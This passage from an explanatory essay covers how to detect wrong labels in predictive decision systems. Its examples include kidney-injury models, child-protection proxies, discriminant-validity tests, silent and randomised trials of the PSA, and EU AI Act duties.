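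The medical case resembles the problem with sepsis alerts. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients. The versions differed in random seed and in one technical component. On held-out data, all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Hospitals usually test kidney function in the morning as part of a large routine panel, and order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring. A model can therefore learn from when a doctor ordered a test as well as from its result.

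To test how much the versions relied on this, the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not needed to diagnose kidney injury. Performance fell by different amounts across versions. When two versions differed only in their seed, the decisions that changed were mostly for different patients and times. A hospital with a different routine for blood tests might do well with one version and badly with the other, and it could not use the original held-out score to choose between them.

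These models score equally well because the held-out data contain too few cases in which they would disagree. The scores are not due to luck, and this can happen even when the label is correct. More data of the same kind would still leave the models tied, so developers have to add another requirement, such as stable predictions when the testing schedule changes. This requirement does not necessarily worsen performance on the original criterion. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without time stamps did just as well on the ordinary held-out data.

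## Checks that can expose a wrong criterion before deployment

Requiring stable predictions can distinguish between models with equal scores, but it does not help if all the models predict the wrong outcome. Developers can check for that fault before anyone relies on the system, using methods that range from an afternoon's discussion to a randomised trial lasting years.

### Writing down what the label leaves out

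The easiest check is to compare what the organisation wants to know with what its records contain. Amanda Coston and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). A team first describes the decision and its aim. It then examines construct validity (whether the label and inputs measure the intended concepts), internal validity (whether the inputs have a defensible causal connection with the label) and external validity (whether the results will hold for the people the organisation will use the system on). Finally, it weighs any problems against other considerations, such as efficiency.

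To examine the label, the team writes down what it would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. Coston and colleagues give the example of a child protection hotline whose staff decide which reports to investigate. The question for the oracle would be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The agency's records show only whether someone reported the child again, perhaps within six months, and whether the authorities removed the child from home, perhaps within two years.

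Both outcomes differ from the oracle's answer. People sometimes report a family again when nothing is wrong, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk. Removal from home is more serious, but the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. Like the housing association's phone calls, an investigation can also change the outcome, because it may lead to help for the parents.

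The housing association would ask the oracle which tenants will lose their homes unless an adviser phones. Comparing this question with the criterion "two months behind with the rent" brings to mind the seasonal workers and the tenants who borrow to pay on time. The word "unless" also shows that the association needs to know what difference a phone call makes, which the rent accounts don't record.

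The exercise reveals only the gaps that participants can think of, and it doesn't measure them. A team could note that cost is an imperfect sign of illness without suspecting how much the gap differs between Black and white patients. Coston and colleagues illustrate their procedure with hypothetical answers and leave the detailed questions to later work with practitioners, so nobody knows how many bad labels it would catch. But it requires almost no resources, and the data scientist in the coeliac project found a fatal flaw by similar reasoning. The UK government's Data Ethics Framework prompts teams to look for historical and selection bias in their data, but Coston and colleagues note that it does not address proxy outcomes.

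### Scoring one model against several outcomes

If an organisation has recorded a second outcome, it can test a finished model against that outcome as well as the one used in training, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and chronic conditions. Liu and colleagues recommend this for court risk scores, where testers can use new arrests and missed court dates. A conclusion is better supported if it holds for several proxies rather than one.

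Another recommended check is to repeat the evaluation under different assumptions about how the proxy relates to the real target. For example, two districts might have 20 and 10 new arrests per 100 released people. If police catch half of all reoffenders in both districts, the true reoffending rates are 40% and 20%. If they catch half in the first district and a quarter in the second, both rates are 40%. A tester who can't find out which assumption is true can still check whether both lead to the same verdict on the score.

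Comparing proxies may not reveal a fault they share, such as missing unsolved crimes. When two proxies disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is closer to the aim, so someone who knows the field has to judge.

Liu and colleagues separate targets that nobody can observe, such as all crime, from targets that an organisation could observe but doesn't, such as detailed health needs. For the second kind, a small sample may be enough to check the criterion. The housing association could ask 200 former tenants why they left and compare their answers with their old scores. That would be too few cases to train a good model, but it could show whether high scores are closely related to losing a home.

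### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing better

A model can predict its label fairly well but predict another outcome even better. Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for this problem in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. In psychology, "discriminant validity" is a measure's ability to distinguish its intended concept from a related one. For example, a depression questionnaire should not mainly detect chronic pain.

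The tester chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the aim, and an impermissible one, which the model should not be predicting. The test then has three steps:

1. Using a separate set of cases, convert the model's scores into calibrated probabilities for each outcome.
2. Calculate each person's loss for each outcome.
3. Test whether the loss is reliably higher for the impermissible outcome.

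With one permissible outcome $y$ and an impermissible outcome $\tilde y$, the difference for person $i$ is

$$\Delta_i=L(\tilde p_i,\tilde y_i)-L(p_i,y_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ are the two calibrated probabilities. The starting hypothesis is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one, and a model passes only if the data make this implausible. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply be too small. The test also assumes that the permissible outcomes reflect the aim better than the impermissible one does.

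Coston tried the test on a model that uses only law students' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median.

| Outcome | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|
| First-year grades above the median (the label) | 0.63 |
| Overall law school grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Being white | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed the test for gender and failed it for race. For 91% of the people, race had the lowest loss of the four outcomes compared. A second version, trained to hide race, also failed.

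The AUC of 0.89 is a serious warning, but the failed test adds little to it because 93% of the people in the data are white. After calibration, a score unrelated to race would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, and its average log loss would be 0.25. An excellent model that got 90% of first-year grades right, and gave each prediction a probability of 90%, would have a higher log loss for grades, 0.33. It would therefore fail the test for race even if its scores were unrelated to race. Coston's calibration step is meant to remove the effect of unequal base rates, but very common and very rare outcomes remain easier to guess. Testers could reduce the problem by measuring how much the model improves on a constant guess for each outcome.

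Coston also tested COMPAS, with new arrests as the permissible outcome. The test did not show that the score predicted arrests better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. For race, the result narrowly missed the required significance level (0.0255 against 0.025), and Coston draws no firm conclusion from it. Even if the score had passed, that would not have shown that arrests are a valid measure of crime.

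Developers can abuse the test by changing the model, the inputs or the outcomes until the model passes. Coston therefore wants them to list every candidate model before testing and to tighten the significance level for each additional test. If a model keeps failing on a large sample, they should reconsider the choice of label before adjusting the model.

### Planting a known error

Developers can also corrupt the labels on purpose and measure how much of the error reaches the predictions. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then raised the men's scores by $b$ points on average, lowered the women's by the same amount, and trained models on the altered scores.

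The models did not receive gender as an input. They worked from embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. To measure the bias, the researchers had language models rewrite each application so that the applicant appeared to be a man or a woman, and compared the two predictions. In theory, the man's version should gain

$$\text{bias}=-0.64+2b\times0.91$$

points, and the measured bias broadly followed this line. The figure 0.91 is the amount by which the rewriting changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. The −0.64 is the bias without any planted error, and it is uncertain by about 0.56 either way. With $b=2$, the same application would score about three points more under a man's name. Leaving out gender gave almost no protection, because the embeddings revealed it with an AUC of 99.6%.

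Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with hundreds of criteria written by experts, such as past courses and work experience. The new models reduced the disparities and selected applicants with higher original scores. This kind of test shows how vulnerable a model is to a biased label, but not whether the real label is biased.

Some tests that alter a tool's input need no labels. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes one such test of Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video. The same video scored much higher after someone digitally added glasses or a bookshelf in the background. Employers could run such a test in a day. Failing it can discredit a tool, but a tool that passes may still be unable to predict who will do the job well. Narayanan knows of no hiring software vendor that has allowed an independent audit of how well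 its tool predicts job performance, although many advertise audits for bias.

### Running the system in silence

In a silent trial, the system scores new cases as they arrive, but decision-makers don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. A silent trial takes more work and time than a test on old records because the organisation has to connect the system to live data and wait for outcomes. But it shows which information is actually available when decisions are made, and whether local cases resemble the training data.

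US courts use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Its developers had data on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Suppose that 10% of people in the training data commit a violent crime, and 30% of those whom a score flags do. In a county where only 1% of people commit one, the same score would be right about fewer than 4% of the people it flags. A silent trial, which computes scores for local defendants without showing them to judges, would reveal this error rate before a judge detained anyone because of the score.

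Silent trials do not expose errors that come from existing decisions. One model of hospital readmissions learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others, because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they recovered well. The model would look accurate in a silent trial, since doctors would go on treating asthma patients intensively, but those patients would be in danger once doctors trusted the score and stopped doing so. A silent trial that uses the training label also repeats any fault in that label, so the organisation should use the trial period to collect a better measure of the outcome for at least some cases.

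### Randomising who sees the score

Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy on a benchmark cannot show whether a decision system helps, because a score affects people only if it changes a decision and the new decision changes the outcome. In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, so even perfect recommendations would have achieved little. A score that predicts poorly might still help if it prompted staff to treat similar cases alike.

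People may also use a score in ways that can't be predicted from its accuracy. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. A study by Albright, described by Liu and colleagues, found that before the change, Black and white defendants were released without money bail at almost the same rate. Afterwards, white defendants rated low or moderate risk benefited more from the change than Black defendants with the same ratings. As with any before-and-after comparison, other changes in Kentucky at the time may have affected the result.

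Random assignment removes that weakness. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime on separate six-point scales, and adds a yes-or-no warning for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying first. Court staff calculated the scores for every case over 30 months, but showed them to the judge only if the case number was even.

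Showing judges the PSA had a negligible effect on their decisions overall, though they were somewhat more lenient towards women when they saw it. Defendants' later conduct also hardly differed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the formula's recommendations with what judges decided without seeing them. In 54.1% of cases, both favoured a signature bond. In another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond and the formula recommended cash bail. The formula therefore recommended cash bail for more than a quarter of the defendants to whom judges gave signature bonds.

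A county that looked only at the 1.5 million training cases would have had good reason to expect the tool to improve decisions. But the trial found hardly any change, and it suggests that following the formula automatically would have led to more cash bail. In contrast, the Cleveland trial of Epic's sepsis alerts led to a more favourable verdict on that tool.

A trial can understate a tool's effect if a judge who sees the score in half of all cases starts to think in its terms in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to study how a trial's design alters the estimated effect. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a newer trial of the PSA in Utah, where the researchers also recorded everything the judges knew about each case. This makes it easier to estimate what would have happened if judges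 had decided alone, with the score, or not at all. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomises which of two equally accurate models produces the score that college admissions reviewers see, to test whether an arbitrary choice between models affects who gets in.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of tenants it needs. Suppose that 2% of tenants lose their homes each year when the housing association's advisers choose whom to phone, and that 1.5% would if the advisers used the score. The association would need about 10,800 tenants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It might need fewer if it counted arrears instead, because they are more common. But a trial depends on its outcome measure as much as a benchmark does, and counting arrears could lead the association to approve a system that does nothing to keep people in their homes.

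### The case for not building the system

Wang and colleagues think many such systems should fail before any trial begins. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for machine learning that predicts a person's future to make a decision about them. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS and Impact Pro.

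Their argument starts from the developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They list seven flaws that undermine these promises:

- accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions
- labels miss the real aim
- training data differ from the cases in use
- social outcomes are hard to predict
- errors fall unequally on different groups
- people cannot easily challenge a decision
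- people adapt their behaviour to the score

Some of the flaws involve conflicts between promises. For instance, a fair appeal requires explanations and staff to review cases, which uses up much of the savings from automation. Because the flaws arise from the method itself, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify each system, and they offer 27 questions to help with this.

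Such questions can stop a bad criterion without any data. For example, a proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients with more years to gain from a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would then have had a better chance of getting a transplant, so people would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

The evidence that the flaws are universal is weaker than the argument that they are. Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems they studied, but for one of these, a life insurance tool, all seven ratings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They also chose the eight for their serious consequences, so the results may not apply to minor uses. They accept that an advertiser predicting who wants a holiday has much less to justify than a court does.

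Defenders of these systems reply that the alternative also relies on poor proxies. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a model. For housing vouchers, that often means priority categories, which combine local ties and health needs with ideas about who deserves help. Judges and caseworkers can be inconsistent and prejudiced. Decades of studies have found that statistical predictions usually match or beat those of human experts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses, but point out that simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning.

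The defenders are right to compare the score with the advisers, but the choice of outcome can decide which looks better. Suppose the score identifies 200 tenants who will fall behind with the rent and the advisers identify 150, while the score identifies 30 tenants who will lose their homes and the advisers identify 45. The score does clearly better on arrears because its developers trained it to predict them. A fair comparison needs an outcome that is close to the aim and that neither side has an advantage in predicting.

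There are also alternatives to both the model and the present method. Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among qualified applicants, published priority categories, or changes that make the resource less scarce. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which adding to very scarce resources usually does more good than targeting the existing ones better. The housing association might help more families by hiring another adviser.

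### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 9 requires the provider to test a system before release against predefined metrics and probability thresholds that suit its intended purpose. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The provider's technical documentation must also explain why those metrics are appropriate, and Article 10 requires the provider to set out its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

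These last two duties come closest to the checks described above, because an honest explanation would have to address the label. But the Act prescribes no particular metric or minimum accuracy, so a provider could truthfully declare a high AUC for predicting a poor label.

The rules also leave providers to work out how to meet their duty to look for bias, as Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) complain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. In experiments on seven data sets, they removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, or changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. Removing people led to less discrimination than researchers commonly assume. Changing labels could do far more damage, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. A provider who checks only whether every group is well represented may therefore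 miss the more serious problem. Ceccon and colleagues could measure the damage because they left the test labels intact, whereas a real provider's test labels usually have the same bias as its training labels.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force six days earlier. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards. The law will presume that a provider who follows these standards has met the corresponding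 duties.

### Should developers fix the metric early?

If a team must name its metric before testing, it can't try several and report the most flattering one. The cluster of published AUCs just above 0.7 and 0.8 suggests that researchers are tempted to do this.

But teams may discover during development that their first choice of measure was a bad one. A strict rule against changes would have prevented the essay-scoring team from replacing kappa. Technical standards could similarly keep a whole industry from replacing a poor measure. If a standard named the AUC for a particular label as acceptable evidence, vendors would have a legal reason to keep using it, and a rival with a better label would have to prove its case without the legal presumption that the standard provides.

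The reason for changing a label or criterion matters more than when the change is made. Developers should be free to replace a label if they have found evidence against it, but not merely because they dislike their score. Organisations could therefore require developers to record the label, the criterion and the reasons for both before training, explain any later change, and report the final system's results on the original measure too. Under these rules, the essay team would have reported a slightly lower kappa with an obvious reason for it, and the diabetes team would have had to report its poor result for heart disease alongside its good one for kidneys.

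The AI Act is less strict. Its wording appears to allow a team to try five labels during development and define its metric just before the final test. A record made before training also does not prevent lock-in after deployment. To prevent that, the buyer could write an expiry date into the contract, so that the label needs a new justification at each renewal.
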